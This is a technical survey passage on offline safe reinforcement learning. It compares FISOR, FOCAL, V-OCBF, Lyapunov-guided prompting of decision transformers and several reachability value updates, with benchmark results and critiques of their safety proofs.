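The reward advantage Aᵣ is the action's estimated return minus the near-best return for that state, which FISOR learns with implicit Q-learning. Aₕ is Qₕ(s,a) − Vₕ(s). The settings 3 and 5 control how far the policy may move from β.

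In the infeasible state above, the action with a danger of 0.5 gets more than 99.9% of the probability. In a feasible state, suppose three equally common actions have reward advantages of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 and danger estimates of 0.4, −0.3 and −0.6. The first action has the highest reward advantage but gets a weight of 0 because it is unsafe. The second gets 82% of the probability and the third 18%.

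The policy is a diffusion model that turns random noise into an action over five steps. It can reproduce a log in which drivers swerve either left or right but never steer straight ahead. Training multiplies the usual loss for each recorded action by w. The danger and reward estimates do not depend on the policy, so errors in the policy cannot feed back into them.

At run time, FISOR draws 16 actions from this model and takes the one with the lowest Qₕ. In the feasible state above, this selects the third action 96% of the time, even though the weighted policy gives the second the highest probability. This step also reintroduces a minimum over generated actions, some of which may not be in the log. The diffusion model keeps them close to recorded actions, but an action is still more likely to be selected if its Qₕ is underestimated.

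### Results on the DSRL benchmark

Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on 26 tasks from DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a standard collection of logs with safe and unsafe runs. The tasks come from three simulators. In Safety-Gymnasium, robots must avoid hazards or stay below a speed limit. In Bullet-Safety-Gym, balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots must stay inside a region or below a speed limit. MetaDrive simulates road traffic.

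A reward of 0 corresponds to the lowest return in the log and 1 to the highest. The cost score is the total cost of an episode divided by a limit, which was 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the others. A policy counts as safe if its average cost score is at most 1. Each result averages three training seeds with 20 episodes per seed. FISOR used the same settings for every task. The table gives reward, then cost.

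| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (9 tasks) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (8 tasks) | MetaDrive (9 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.35, 6.05 | 0.72, 10.58 | 0.40, 3.21 |
| Constrained decision transformer | 0.50, 4.31 | 0.63, 2.09 | 0.25, 1.45 |
| Constraints-penalised Q-learning | 0.02, 10.58 | 0.32, 5.28 | −0.06, 0.24 |
| FISOR | 0.30, 0.35 | 0.39, 0.10 | 0.36, 0.25 |

FISOR was the only one of seven methods to stay within the cost limit on all 26 tasks, and it had the highest reward among the safe methods on 20 of them. However, the benchmark's definition of safety allows some violations, and FISOR's average cost rounded to 0.00 on only 7 tasks. On one of those 7, in which a robot must swim within a speed limit, FISOR's return was lower than that of any recorded run.

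FISOR depends heavily on its training signal in infeasible states. When Zheng and colleagues removed that signal, the average cost score on six car tasks rose from 0.53 to 4.09. A policy that started in the feasible region and never left it would not need the signal, so FISOR must often have been in states it rated as infeasible. Replacing the diffusion model with a simple Gaussian policy raised the score from 0.53 to 2.27.

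### Worst-case values and summed costs

Zheng and colleagues tested the worst-case value by replacing it with a discounted sum of costs and leaving the rest of FISOR unchanged. On the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, the average reward fell from 0.39 to −0.03 and the average cost score rose from 0.10 to 1.12, with costs exceeding the limit on two tasks.

The summed cost performs badly because it is never negative, so a state is feasible only if its sum is exactly zero. A network error of 0.01 is enough to make a safe state look infeasible. The worst-case value of a safe state can be as low as −1, which leaves room for error. In a navigation task with two hazards, the summed cost wrongly marked a large area as infeasible, even though the test accepted sums up to 0.001. The worst-case value gave a feasible region close to the true one.

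A higher threshold would also give the summed cost some room for error, but would allow some violations. The comparison therefore shows that a negative margin helps, but not how much of the gain comes from taking a maximum instead of a sum.

### Physical danger and unfamiliarity

Without discounting, FISOR uses the same recursion as the Lyapunov density model (LDM), with the constraint function h in place of the energy E. A low value therefore means far from a violation rather than well covered by the data. FISOR handles distribution shift separately, by taking the minimum over recorded actions during training and staying near the behaviour policy at deployment. Like the earlier one-step constraints, these measures do not prevent the policy from reaching states that the data does not cover.

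For example, suppose the system is s' = 2s + a, with actions between −1 and 1, and the safety rule forbids states beyond ±10. The log covers only states between −1.5 and 1.5, so it contains no violation. Then h = −1 at every recorded point, and a network that always outputs −1 fits both losses perfectly, making every recorded action appear safe. But from s = 1.2, even applying the strongest correction, a = −1, at every step leads to 1.4, 1.8, 2.6, 4.2, 7.4 and 13.8, which breaks the rule on the sixth step. An LDM trained on the same log would reject s = 1.2.

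FISOR does better than an LDM if the log contains many recordings of a fallen robot, because it recognises that state as a violation.

Weighted cloning can also make rare action sequences common. In the earlier example, the behaviour policy turns left 10% of the time. FISOR caps the weights in feasible states at 100. If turning left has that weight and the other actions have a weight of 1, the new policy turns left 92% of the time. About 42% of its runs then begin with ten left turns, compared with one in ten billion in the log.

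Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their safety argument assumes a bound on how much more often the policy visits a state than that state appears in the data, and they call enforcing such a bound a longstanding challenge for offline learning. In their benchmarks, drift away from the data did not push the average cost over its limit, but they measured only reward and cost, not how often the policy left the data.

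### Danger labels from recorded runs

Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, avoid bootstrapping when they label dangerous actions. Their score is the largest discounted cost over the next H steps of the recorded runs:

F(s,a) = average of [max over 0 ≤ t < H of γᵗc(sₜ,aₜ)]

Safe steps have zero cost, so a violation within H steps always makes the score positive, regardless of discounting. However, the score reflects what the recorded controller did next, not the best it could have done. If a driver changes lanes safely and crashes ten steps later through inattention, the lane change gets a high score. The method also assumes that once a violation becomes unavoidable, it happens within a fixed number of steps.

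A generative network then produces additional state-action pairs, including slightly altered ones, and a classifier trained on the scores helps identify those that are unsafe or unfamiliar. Training raises the cost estimates and lowers the reward estimates for these pairs. This resembles conservative Q-learning, whereas FISOR leaves the estimates for unfamiliar actions unchanged and avoids using them. The policy must still keep summed cost within a limit. Tao and colleagues report competitive performance on DSRL, with the clearest improvement in safety.

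### Following the slope of the value estimates

FISOR's exponential weights magnify errors in the reward estimates. If Aᵣ is too high by 0.5, the action's weight in a feasible state is about 4.5 times too large, and an error of 1 makes it 20 times too large. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, keep FISOR's danger estimates but replace the weighted cloning. Their method, FOCAL, trains a network to reproduce each recorded action a as a slightly improved action â. Apart from a term that regularises the network, it minimises

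- |a − â|² − λᵣQᵣ(s,â) in feasible states, where Qᵣ is the estimated return
- |a − â|² + λₕQₕ(s,â) in infeasible states

The first term keeps â near the recorded action a, and the second moves it in the direction that increases reward or reduces danger. At the optimum, the distance between a and â is λ/2 times the slope of the value estimate. With λᵣ = 0.1 and a slope of 2, the action moves by 0.1. An error in the slope changes this distance proportionally, not exponentially.

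But FOCAL has to evaluate actions that the log may not contain, which FISOR's training avoids. Moving away from a recorded action can also cross the safety boundary. If Qₕ rises by 3 per unit of action, a move of 0.1 from a recorded action with Qₕ = −0.1 raises Qₕ to 0.2. Keswani and colleagues prove a limit on this increase during training, but the limit does not cover actions at deployment.

At run time, FOCAL generates 16 actions and takes the one with the highest estimated reward among those with Qₕ ≤ 0. If none qualify, it takes the least dangerous one. It also narrows the spread of the random inputs as Vₕ approaches zero, which keeps actions close to typical ones near danger. The spread depends on estimated danger, not familiarity, so it is widest in an unfamiliar state that the network wrongly rates as very safe.

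The tests used the same cost limits and number of seeds as FISOR's, but replaced two Safety-Gymnasium tasks:

| Task group | FISOR reward | FOCAL reward | FISOR cost | FOCAL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| MetaDrive | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

FOCAL and FISOR both stayed within the cost limit on all 26 tasks, and FOCAL had the higher reward on 16. In MetaDrive, FOCAL's cost was almost three times FISOR's, with no gain in reward. FOCAL was much faster because it generates each action in one pass. It took 1.43 seconds to run a thousand steps with a simulated walking robot, compared with about 18 seconds for FISOR.

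Keswani and colleagues also compared the danger estimates with what happened later in each episode. On the three tasks with violations, the network rated the chosen action as safe in 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that preceded or included a violation. Poor actions later in the episode may account for some of these errors, but the errors explain why the method offers no guarantee for individual states.

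Another test used only the 20% of recorded runs with the lowest cost for training. FOCAL stayed within the limit on all three tasks, but its reward fell from 0.83 to 0.27 on the hopper and from 0.81 to 0.46 on a four-legged robot. The selected runs still included violations, because fewer than 3% of the original runs had none, which was too few to train on. The test therefore does not show how FOCAL performs with a log that contains no failures.

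### Using the feasible region in a safety filter

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, use expectile regression to train a barrier function for a safety filter. Their barrier B is positive in safe states, so it corresponds to −Vₕ, and its training target is

−(1−γ)h(s) + γ min{−h(s), B(s')}

The fit favours high values of B, again using only recorded transitions. It has no separate estimate for each action, so it cannot distinguish a good action from a lucky outcome. If the only recorded action leads equally often to B = 1 and B = −1, with no violation yet, an expectile level of 0.9 gives B = 0.8 as γ approaches 1, so the state looks safe despite a 50% chance of failure. FISOR's Qₕ would average the two outcomes to zero before comparing actions. The problem does not arise when the dynamics are deterministic.

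At deployment, the filter applies the usual barrier condition to the actions of a behaviour-cloning policy. To predict how an action affects B, it uses a dynamics model trained on the same log. The table shows the results for a simulated vehicle that had to avoid an obstacle, with 500 episodes and five seeds:

| Method | Safe episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning alone | 48.9% | 20.5 |
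| In-distribution barrier function | 92.9% | 48.2 |
| Barrier trained through the learned dynamics | 94.6% | 46.4 |
| FISOR | 95.8% | 52.3 |
| V-OCBF | 98.3% | 54.9 |
| V-OCBF with the true dynamics in the filter | 99.5% | 55.9 |

Using the learned dynamics only in the filter lowered safety by 1.2 percentage points, while using them to train the barrier lowered it by far more. V-OCBF also had the fewest violations on five simulated robots with speed limits. Tayal and colleagues attribute its advantage over FISOR to the filter, which checks every action.

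The guarantee requires an exact barrier and an exact dynamics model, and the paper describes the safety of the learned version as empirical. The filter may also choose any action within the vehicle's physical limits, including one that is absent from the log and for which the model is wrong.

### A feasible region from real driving data

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) learned a feasible region from data recorded on a real car in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*. Five professional drivers made more than 300 emergency manoeuvres around an obstacle, and the team added mirrored and shifted copies to reach about 4.4 million transitions. The constraint function is positive if the car overlaps the obstacle or becomes unstable. Training uses FISOR's two losses with τ = 0.8 and gives more weight to states near the boundary.

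The method's theory includes the worst possible disturbance, such as a change in road grip, but its training target uses only the recorded next state. The target therefore reflects the disturbances that occurred rather than the worst possible ones.

Only the feasible region was learned offline. The driving policy was then trained in a simulator, with a cost wherever Vₕ was positive. It avoided the obstacle and returned to its lane in every run across ten seeds. A policy whose cost depended on the present value of h also avoided every collision but completed the manoeuvre in only 70% of runs, so looking ahead improved the return to the lane.

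In a real-car test at about 15 metres per second on a slippery surface, the policy's peak sideways speed was 0.67 metres per second, compared with 1.24 for a conventional planner and controller. Its peak rate of rotation was also about half that of the conventional system. Jiang and colleagues leave distribution shift to future work. The simulator can take the car into states that the drivers never reached, where the safety cost depends on values of Vₕ that no recorded transition has corrected.

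## Applying a Lyapunov condition at deployment without retraining (2026)

Lyapunov density models (LDMs) and FISOR both need a value function trained on the log before the controller can run. Someone who already has a trained controller may prefer to change only its input. Seungyub Han, Hyungjin Kim and Jungwoo Lee proposed a way to do this, called Self-Alignment for Safety (SAS), in *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment*, presented at the AISTATS conference in May 2026. SAS simulates several runs from the starting state, selects one with a Lyapunov-style test, and gives the controller a short piece of that run as an example to continue.

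### Decision transformers and prompts

The controller is a decision transformer. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to choose actions by continuing a sequence. Each step of a recorded run becomes three entries: the return still to come, the state and the action. The network learns to predict each action from the most recent steps. At deployment, the user sets a target return, such as 80. If the first step earns 2, the target drops to 78. Training does not bootstrap, so a wrong value for an unseen action can't spread to other states. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites this as a reason to build safe controllers this way.

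The constrained decision transformer (CDT) adds a fourth entry to the decision transformer's input, the cost the controller may still incur. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the average cost score across five tasks was 4.42 with this entry alone, above the limit of 1. The full method, which also randomises the actions and relabels some training runs, reached 0.72. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the costs of trained CDT policies still may not match the costs the user asks for.

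A prompt can help because a log often mixes several styles of behaviour. Suppose half the recorded drivers are careful and brake at 80% of the steps near an obstacle, while the other half brake at 40%. A careful driver is then 32 times as likely as one of the others to brake five steps in a row. Given a prompt with five such steps, a transformer that has learned both styles should continue as a careful driver would with a probability of about 97%. Han, Kim and Lee describe prompting as inference about which skill the controller should use.

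SAS also needs predictions of the next state, which an ordinary decision transformer does not make. Han, Kim and Lee add a decoder that generates plausible next states and train it with the rest of the network. SAS therefore avoids retraining only if the transformer already has such a decoder.

### Energy from simulated runs

The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted number of times it is expected to visit a state-action pair:

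ρ(s,a) = sum over t ≥ 1 of γᵗ⁻¹ × (probability that sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

SAS defines the energy of a state-action pair as E(s,a) = −ln ρ(s,a), where ρ is the pair's discounted occupancy. For example, with γ = 0.9, if half of all runs visit a pair at step 3 and no run visits it at any other step, its occupancy is 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.405 and its energy is 0.90.

An LDM computes energy from the density of the recorded data, whereas SAS computes it from runs that the transformer simulates. The two methods assign low energy to the same states only if the simulated runs resemble the recorded data. If a prediction error sends many simulated runs into the same unrecorded state, that state gets high occupancy and therefore low energy. In practice, SAS estimates the energy from short segments of simulated runs, three steps long by default.

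### Choosing the prompt

The algorithm has two stages, with five simulated runs in each by default:

1. Simulate N runs from the starting state.
2. Compute the energy at every step, and record each run's highest energy and when it occurs.
3. Select the run whose highest energy is lowest.
4. Cut out the K steps that end at that run's energy peak. This segment, five steps long by default, is the provisional prompt.
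5. Simulate M new runs from the same starting state, now with the provisional prompt in front.
6. In each new run, count the steps on which the Lyapunov value does not rise.
7. Select the run with the highest count, and again cut out the K steps that end at its energy peak.
8. Start the real run with this second segment as the prompt.

For example, if three runs have energies of (1, 2, 6, 2), (3, 3, 4, 3) and (1, 1, 5, 1), the first stage selects the second run because it has the lowest peak (4), even though it also has the highest average.

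Unlike an LDM planner, which checks every action, SAS chooses the prompt once, before the run starts, and does not check individual actions afterwards. The basic decision transformer in these experiments takes only 20 steps as input at a time, and a Safety-Gymnasium run can last 1,000 steps, so the prompt is soon dropped from the input unless the program keeps it there.

### A Lyapunov value that falls as energy rises

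The Lyapunov function of SAS is

G(s,a) = min over policies of [max over t of E(sₜ,aₜ)] − E(s,a)

G is the lowest achievable peak energy minus the present energy. In the proofs, the peak is a single number taken from the simulated runs, so in the run with energies (3, 3, 4, 3), G is 1, 1, 0 and 1.

With the peak fixed, G falls exactly when the energy rises. At every step, a run with energies (1, 2, 3, 4) passes the test in step 6 and a run with energies (4, 3, 2, 1) fails it. As written, the second stage favours runs that become steadily less familiar, which is the opposite of what a stability constraint should do.

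G can also be low when the energy is high. If every step of a run has an energy of 20, G is zero throughout, although the whole run is unfamiliar. An LDM rules this out by requiring G ≥ E. Adding E back to the SAS function would restore the peak energy, which is what an LDM records. SAS protects against unfamiliar states in its first stage, which compares the peaks directly.

The algorithm ends the prompt at the energy peak because the formula makes G zero there, and the proof treats the point where G is zero as the equilibrium. But the system need not come to rest at the peak, which is also the least familiar point of the run. The prompt gives the transformer five steps that lead to the peak and none that lead away from it. A possible defence is that this segment shows how a relatively good run handles its hardest moment, but the experiments do not compare it with a segment cut elsewhere.

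### The probability bound

Han, Kim and Lee bound the probability that the selected run leaves the set of pairs with energies between c₁ and c₂:

probability ≤ (Ē/c₂)ᴺᵀ + exp(−2Mκ²(c₂−c₁)²/(TL²))

Ē is the average energy over the log, T is the length of a run, L limits how much G can change in one step, and κ is a scaling constant. The bound approaches zero as N and M grow.

The first term uses Markov's inequality. If a non-negative quantity averages 2, it is 8 or more at most a quarter of the time. With Ē = 2, c₂ = 8, N = 5 and T = 10, the term is 0.25⁵⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. But that is the probability that all 50 simulated points have an energy of at least 8, and a run leaves the set as soon as one of its points does. If a quarter of the points are that high, independently of each other, about 94% of ten-step runs contain at least one such point, and all five runs do about 75% of the time.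 Longer runs make this more likely, even though they make the term smaller.

The second term uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a count is likely to exceed its average. The proof applies it to the number of steps that fail the Lyapunov test but treats the average of that number as zero. If each of ten steps fails half the time, three or more failures occur in about 95% of runs, but the formula gives 17%. This term is also meant to cover runs whose energy drops below c₁, which are more familiar than required and need no protection.

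Even a corrected bound would apply only to simulated runs. The proof assumes that the points in these runs are drawn independently from the logged data, and it does not account for errors in the world model. A real run can therefore leave the region covered by the data when the simulated run does not, as in the example by Seo and colleagues in which the model predicted that a car would jump out of a forbidden region.

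### High occupancy and low cost

SAS does not use cost labels to choose a prompt, so it can reduce cost only if familiar states are also safe. The occupancy measure does not ensure that they are. A policy's expected cost is the sum of ρ(s,a) × c(s,a) over all state-action pairs. With γ = 0.99, a policy that stays forever in a state with a cost of 1 per step has an occupancy of 100 there and an expected cost of 100, even though the state has the lowest possible energy.

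The paper's appendix connects occupancy with cost by assuming that costly pairs already have low occupancy, which implies that any pair with high occupancy has low cost. But this assumes a policy that already avoids costly states, so the argument cannot show that SAS would make an unsafe policy safe.

### Results with and without cost information

The main test used 12 Safety-Gymnasium tasks from the DSRL benchmark, with three cost limits (20, 40 and 80), three seeds and 20 episodes per setting. With SAS, CDT's average cost score fell from 1.18 to 0.895, while its reward stayed almost the same (0.389 and 0.392). Average cost was within the limit on nine tasks, up from three. Cost fell on nine tasks and rose on three. On PointPush1 and CarPush1 it rose slightly but stayed well within the limit. On PointGoal1, where a simulated robot must reach a goal without touching hazards, it rose from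 1.12 to 1.27, more than the reported variation between runs.

Averaging over three limits can hide violations. A policy with a total cost of 30 has normalized costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 under the three limits. The average is 0.875, so the policy counts as safe even though it exceeds the strictest limit by 50%.

The 12 cost scores for CDT without SAS are also identical to those in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023). If Han, Kim and Lee took them from that paper, part of the improvement could come from a new training run or the added decoder instead of the prompt.

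A separate comparison used the basic decision transformer, which has no cost information, on the same 12 tasks. The averages come from the conference poster for *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment*:

| Prompt | Reward | Cost | Episodes with any cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.374 | 1.242 | 89% |
| Random simulated segment | 0.392 | 1.125 | 90% |
| Segment from the run with the highest peak energy | 0.375 | 1.165 | 88% |
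| SAS | 0.401 | 1.033 | 87% |

A random prompt achieved more than half of the cost reduction, and even a prompt chosen for its high energy lowered the cost. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having any prompt, and less of it from how the prompt is selected. SAS reduced the total cost but hardly changed how many episodes contained a violation, so it is far from the zero-violation goal of methods such as FISOR.

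On eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, SAS reduced CDT's cost from 1.04 to 0.37 but halved its reward, from 0.68 to 0.34. The paper's comparison of SAS with FISOR is not reliable. The two sets of results used different cost limits, and several of the paper's FISOR figures for Point tasks match those Zheng and colleagues reported for car tasks or for the Safety-Gymnasium average.

The MuJoCo robot simulations have no cost labels. A failure there is an episode that ends early, for instance because the robot falls. "Expert" and "medium" describe the policy that produced the log.

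| Task and log | Failure rate without SAS | Failure rate with SAS | Reward without SAS | Reward with SAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, expert | 0.20 | 0.10 | 98.5 | 103.5 |
| Humanoid, medium | 0.97 | 0.87 | 40.5 | 50.6 |
| Walker2d, medium | 0.54 | 0.46 | 82.2 | 89.5 |
| Hopper, expert | 0.05 | 0.03 | 110.7 | 110.7 |
| Hopper, medium | 1 | 1 | 86.6 | 87.5 |

SAS halved the failures on Humanoid with expert data, but the hopper trained on medium data still failed in every episode.

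### What the ablations separate

Han, Kim and Lee tested the Lyapunov condition by removing the second stage on three tasks. The full method had a lower cost on all three and a lower failure rate on two, but its failure rate was slightly higher on CarGoal1. They conclude that the condition stabilises long runs. However, the second stage also simulates new runs from a selected prompt, which could lower the cost whatever rule then picks among them. Choosing one of the new runs at random would separate the two effects. This test would be especially useful because the condition as printed rewards rising energy.

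Although the bound shrinks with more runs, simulating 100 runs per stage instead of five made no significant difference overall and raised the cost on PointGoal1. Han, Kim and Lee suggest that a very large number of runs can favour extremely common behaviour at the expense of the task. Estimating the energy over ten steps gave the lowest cost on CarGoal1 and the highest on PointGoal1. Joining five segments into one prompt raised the cost, while changing the prompt length had no consistent effect.

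### Dependence on safe demonstrations

Han, Kim and Lee attribute the lower costs to expert demonstrations being concentrated in safe regions, which makes familiar states mostly safe. The benchmark's design only partly supports this explanation. Liu and colleagues trained experts under a range of cost limits, then removed similar runs to keep the logs diverse. In the 12 main tasks, the recorded runs with the highest costs have totals of 100 to 400, well above the limits used in the tests. But if each violation adds 1 to the total, a 1,000-step run with a total of 100 has no violations on at least 90% of its steps. Most recorded states can therefore be safe even when many runs exceed the limit.

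The results also depend on how safe the logged behaviour is. In Liu and colleagues' tests on the 12 main tasks, behaviour cloning on the whole log had an average cost of 1.06, and the basic decision transformer with SAS had 1.03. On 12 further tasks, the eight from Bullet-Safety-Gym and four in which a robot must circle inside a boundary, cloning averaged 3.82. The basic transformer with SAS averaged 1.63 on these tasks and exceeded the limit on every one, while CDT with SAS stayed within the limit on all 12. CDT takes the allowed cost as an input, so its simulated runs can already tend towards low cost before SAS selects the most familiar.

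SAS could make the controller worse if most of the logged runs are unsafe. If 80% of the runs cut through a hazard and 20% go around it, the hazard has an energy of 0.22 and the detour 1.61, ignoring discounting. The first stage therefore prefers a run through the hazard and uses it as the example to follow. Han, Kim and Lee acknowledge that the method relies on data density instead of explicit cost constraints. The benchmark includes a filter that can remove low-cost, high-reward runs to imitate a log from reckless policies. Running SAS on such a log would test their explanation directly.

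## Corrections to the discounted min-max update (2026)

An update for learning worst-case values from data must meet three requirements. It needs a single fixed point, so that training has only one solution to converge to. The zero level of that solution must mark the true feasible region, and its values must stay large enough for a neural network to learn them when a violation lies far ahead. Wang and Zhang (2026) observe in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods do not meet all three at once. The undiscounted min-max update puts the zero level in the right place and keeps values at full size, but it has many fixed points. The discounted update of 2019 has only one, but with γ = 0.99 it can rate a state as safe when a crash is certain 69 steps later.

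Five works published between June and November 2026 offer different remedies. Only Wang and Zhang designed theirs for a fixed log.

### Keeping the right sign under a discount

In July, El-Hajj and colleagues published an update that discounts the value without moving its zero level. They derive it in continuous time for reaching a target and state that the same results hold for avoiding a failure. For a safety rule in discrete time, it becomes

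V(s) ← max{h(s), γ × min over a of V(f(s,a))}

Kang and colleagues had used this form in 2022 to train Lyapunov density models (LDMs), with the energy E in place of h.

The update is a contraction for the same reason as the 2019 one: γ multiplies the only term that contains V. The single fixed point is

V(s) = min over policies of [max over t ≥ 0 of γᵗh(sₜ)]

Since γᵗ is positive, the discount changes the size of a penalty but never its sign. V is therefore positive if a violation is unavoidable, and not otherwise. The 2019 update lacks this property. The table compares the two for γ = 0.99, with h = −1 before the crash and +1 from the crash onward:

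| Unavoidable crash | True value | 2019 update | July 2026 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps ahead | 1 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 69 steps ahead | 1 | −0.0003 | 0.50 |
| 200 steps ahead | 1 | −0.73 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 steps ahead | 1 | −0.9999 | 0.00004 |
| Never | −1 | −1 | 0 |

On a run that stays safe forever, γᵗh(sₜ) approaches zero from below, so every state in the feasible region gets a value of exactly 0, which leaves no margin for error. A network error of 0.001 can hide any crash more than 687 steps ahead or make a safe state look unsafe. The July update therefore meets the first two demands but not the third.

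The method also needs known dynamics, because El-Hajj and colleagues compute each training target by simulating a set of possible actions from the sampled state. They leave open whether training converges with a neural network, since fitting the network between updates can undo the contraction. They tested the method on the Dubins car, a simulated car that moves at constant speed and is controlled only by steering. The zero level of the learned function closely matched that of an undiscounted numerical solution.

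### Contraction without shrinking the values

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, obtain a contraction without any discount. Their November method computes the worst penalty over a finite period, which they divide into time slices. They start from the last slice, where V equals h, and work backward. If V′ is the finished function for the following slice, the function for the present one solves

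V(s) = max{h(s), (1−β)V′(s) + β × min over a of V(s⁺)}

Here s⁺ is the state after a short move under action a. The weight β is Δₜ/(Δₜ + Δₛ), where Δₜ is the time between slices and Δₛ is the duration of the move. To derive the formula from the original differential equation, Lee and colleagues replace the rate of change over time with (V′(s) − V(s))/Δₜ and the rate of change along the motion with (V(s⁺) − V(s))/Δₛ. They then set the sum of the two to zero and solve for V(s), which gives the weighted average.

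The computation holds V′ fixed while solving for V, so each round shrinks a difference of D between two candidates for V to at most βD. With equal steps, β is 0.5, and seven rounds reduce the error to below 1% of its initial value, compared with 459 rounds for the 2019 update at γ = 0.99. However, every slice needs its own rounds and its own network.

The values keep their size because the two weights add up to 1. In the earlier example of a state that leads only back to itself, with h = −1, any V ≥ −1 solved the undiscounted equation. With V′ = −1, the only solution to the new equation is −1.

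The approximation error is in the timing. The formula in effect lets time pass without motion with probability 1−β and moves the system without time passing with probability β. When the two step sizes are equal, the system makes 100 moves on average over 100 time slices, with a standard deviation of about 14, so the value mixes the outcomes of shorter and longer runs. Lee and colleagues prove that this error vanishes as both step sizes shrink to zero. They show that the scheme preserves the order of value functions, stays bounded and approaches the original equation, which together imply convergence by an established theorem.

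The method needs known dynamics and guarantees safety only for the chosen period. It was tested on systems with up to 40 state variables. On a simulated drone that moves vertically, 0.06% of the states it rated safe were unsafe, compared with 1.41% for the best alternative. It did worse on the 40-variable system, where the figures were 3.04% and 0.25%. But in two-dimensional cross-sections of that system, its boundary between safe and unsafe states had the wrong number of curves in 27% of cases, compared with 72% for the alternative.

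*λ-Reachability*, published in June, changes the training target to the largest penalty over the next n steps of a run, where n is random with an average of 1/(1−λ). With probability δⁿ, the maximum also includes the estimated value of the state reached after those n steps.

Two value functions can give different targets only if the estimate is included, so the update multiplies their difference by the average of δⁿ. This factor is about 0.50 when λ = δ = 0.99. Raising λ to 0.999 lowers the factor to 0.09 and brings the fixed point closer to the true value. The proof shows that the fixed point lies between the average of the observed maximums and the true value, and these two bounds converge as λ approaches 1. In the crash example, the value with λ = δ = 0.99 stays positive up to 166 steps before the crash, compared with 68 for the 2019 update at γ = 0.99.

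The method needs no model, but it evaluates only the policy that produced the runs. On an offline log, it would classify a state as dangerous if the recorded controller later made an avoidable mistake.

In tests with a simulated humanoid robot, the method wrongly rated 0.2% of unsafe states as safe on flat ground, 6.5% on rough ground and 6.1% with moving obstacles. The figures for the 2019 update were 49%, 60% and 60%. With λ set to 0, which gives a one-step update with very little discounting, the method did about as badly as the 2019 update. The failures in these tests therefore came mainly from how slowly one-step updates pass information back along a run, and less from the discount.

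### A joint update for safety and reward

The October update by Rao and colleagues combines the safety value with the reward that the policy is meant to earn. It uses a safety margin g, which corresponds to −h, so larger values are safer. Without the worst-case disturbance that the full version includes, the update is

Q(s,a) ← (1−γ) min{r(s,a), g(s)} + γ min{r(s,a) + max over a' of Q(s',a'), S(s,a)}

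S is the 2019 safety value of the current policy, with its sign reversed, and the agent learns it alongside Q. S acts as a cap, so a high reward cannot make up for a low safety value.

If S is fixed, the update is a contraction, again because γ multiplies the only term that contains Q. But S depends on the policy, which depends on Q. A tiny change in Q can switch the preferred action and change S abruptly, so the contraction argument does not cover the combined system. Rao and colleagues therefore update S in much larger steps than Q. In their proof, S settles to its values for the current policy while Q barely changes, and Q then changes based on those values. For finite numbers of states and actions, they prove convergence to the values of the best safe policy, provided that learning ends up close to a safe policy.

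The theorem also requires the designer to multiply the safety margin by a large constant K, so that the cap does not reduce the value of safe actions. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, K must be at least 101 divided by the lowest safety value that any safe policy has in the feasible region. If that value is 0.05, K must be at least 2,020, and if it is zero, no K is large enough. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that a large K can make training unstable and that users have to tune it.

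The update does not correct the zero level of the 2019 value. It does not require known dynamics, but the agent collects its own data. In 11 simulated environments with an adversary disturbing the robot, its average cost was at most 0.03 over 1,500 test runs per environment. A conventional safety filter had an average cost of up to 0.35 and earned less reward in ten of the 11 environments.

### Monotone Viability Learning

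Wang and Zhang replace the value function with a sequence of sets. K₀ contains every state that does not break the safety rule now, and each further set removes the states from which no action leads back into the previous one:

Kₖ₊₁ = the states in Kₖ from which some action leads to Kₖ

Kₖ therefore contains the states from which the controller can obey the rule for the next k steps. Each set depends only on the completed set before it, so the computation cannot converge to a wrong fixed point. Membership is binary, so it does not decrease with distance.

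This is the recursion that Bertsekas studied in 1972. Wang and Zhang prove that the sets shrink to the feasible region if K₀ is closed, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and the dynamics are continuous. The main step shows that from any state that belongs to every Kₖ, some action leads to another such state. For each k, the actions that lead from the state to Kₖ form a nonempty, closed and bounded set. These sets are nested, so they have an action in common, and it leads to a state in every Kₖ. This reasoning fails if the controller can choose among infinitely many whole numbers, as in the earlier counterexample for LDMs.

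A chain has four states, A, B, C and D, and only D breaks the rule. From A, the controller can wait or move to B. B always leads to C, and C always leads to D.

1. K₀ contains A, B and C.
2. The first layer removes C, because its only successor is D. K₁ contains A and B.
3. The second layer removes B, because its only successor is C. K₂ contains only A.

Further layers change nothing, since the controller can wait in A forever.

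A network can learn the sets from a log by predicting a label from the state at each layer. A recorded transition gets the label 1 if it involves no violation and leads into the previous set, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the recorded controller waits in A 20% of the time. At the third layer, waiting gets the label 1 and moving to B gets 0. An ordinary classifier therefore outputs 0.2 for A, even though A belongs in the set because one safe action is enough.

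Wang and Zhang therefore weight labels of 1 by τ = 0.995 and labels of 0 by 0.005, much like FISOR's expectile regression. This multiplies the odds of success by 199. In A, the odds rise from 0.25 to about 50, so the network outputs 0.98.

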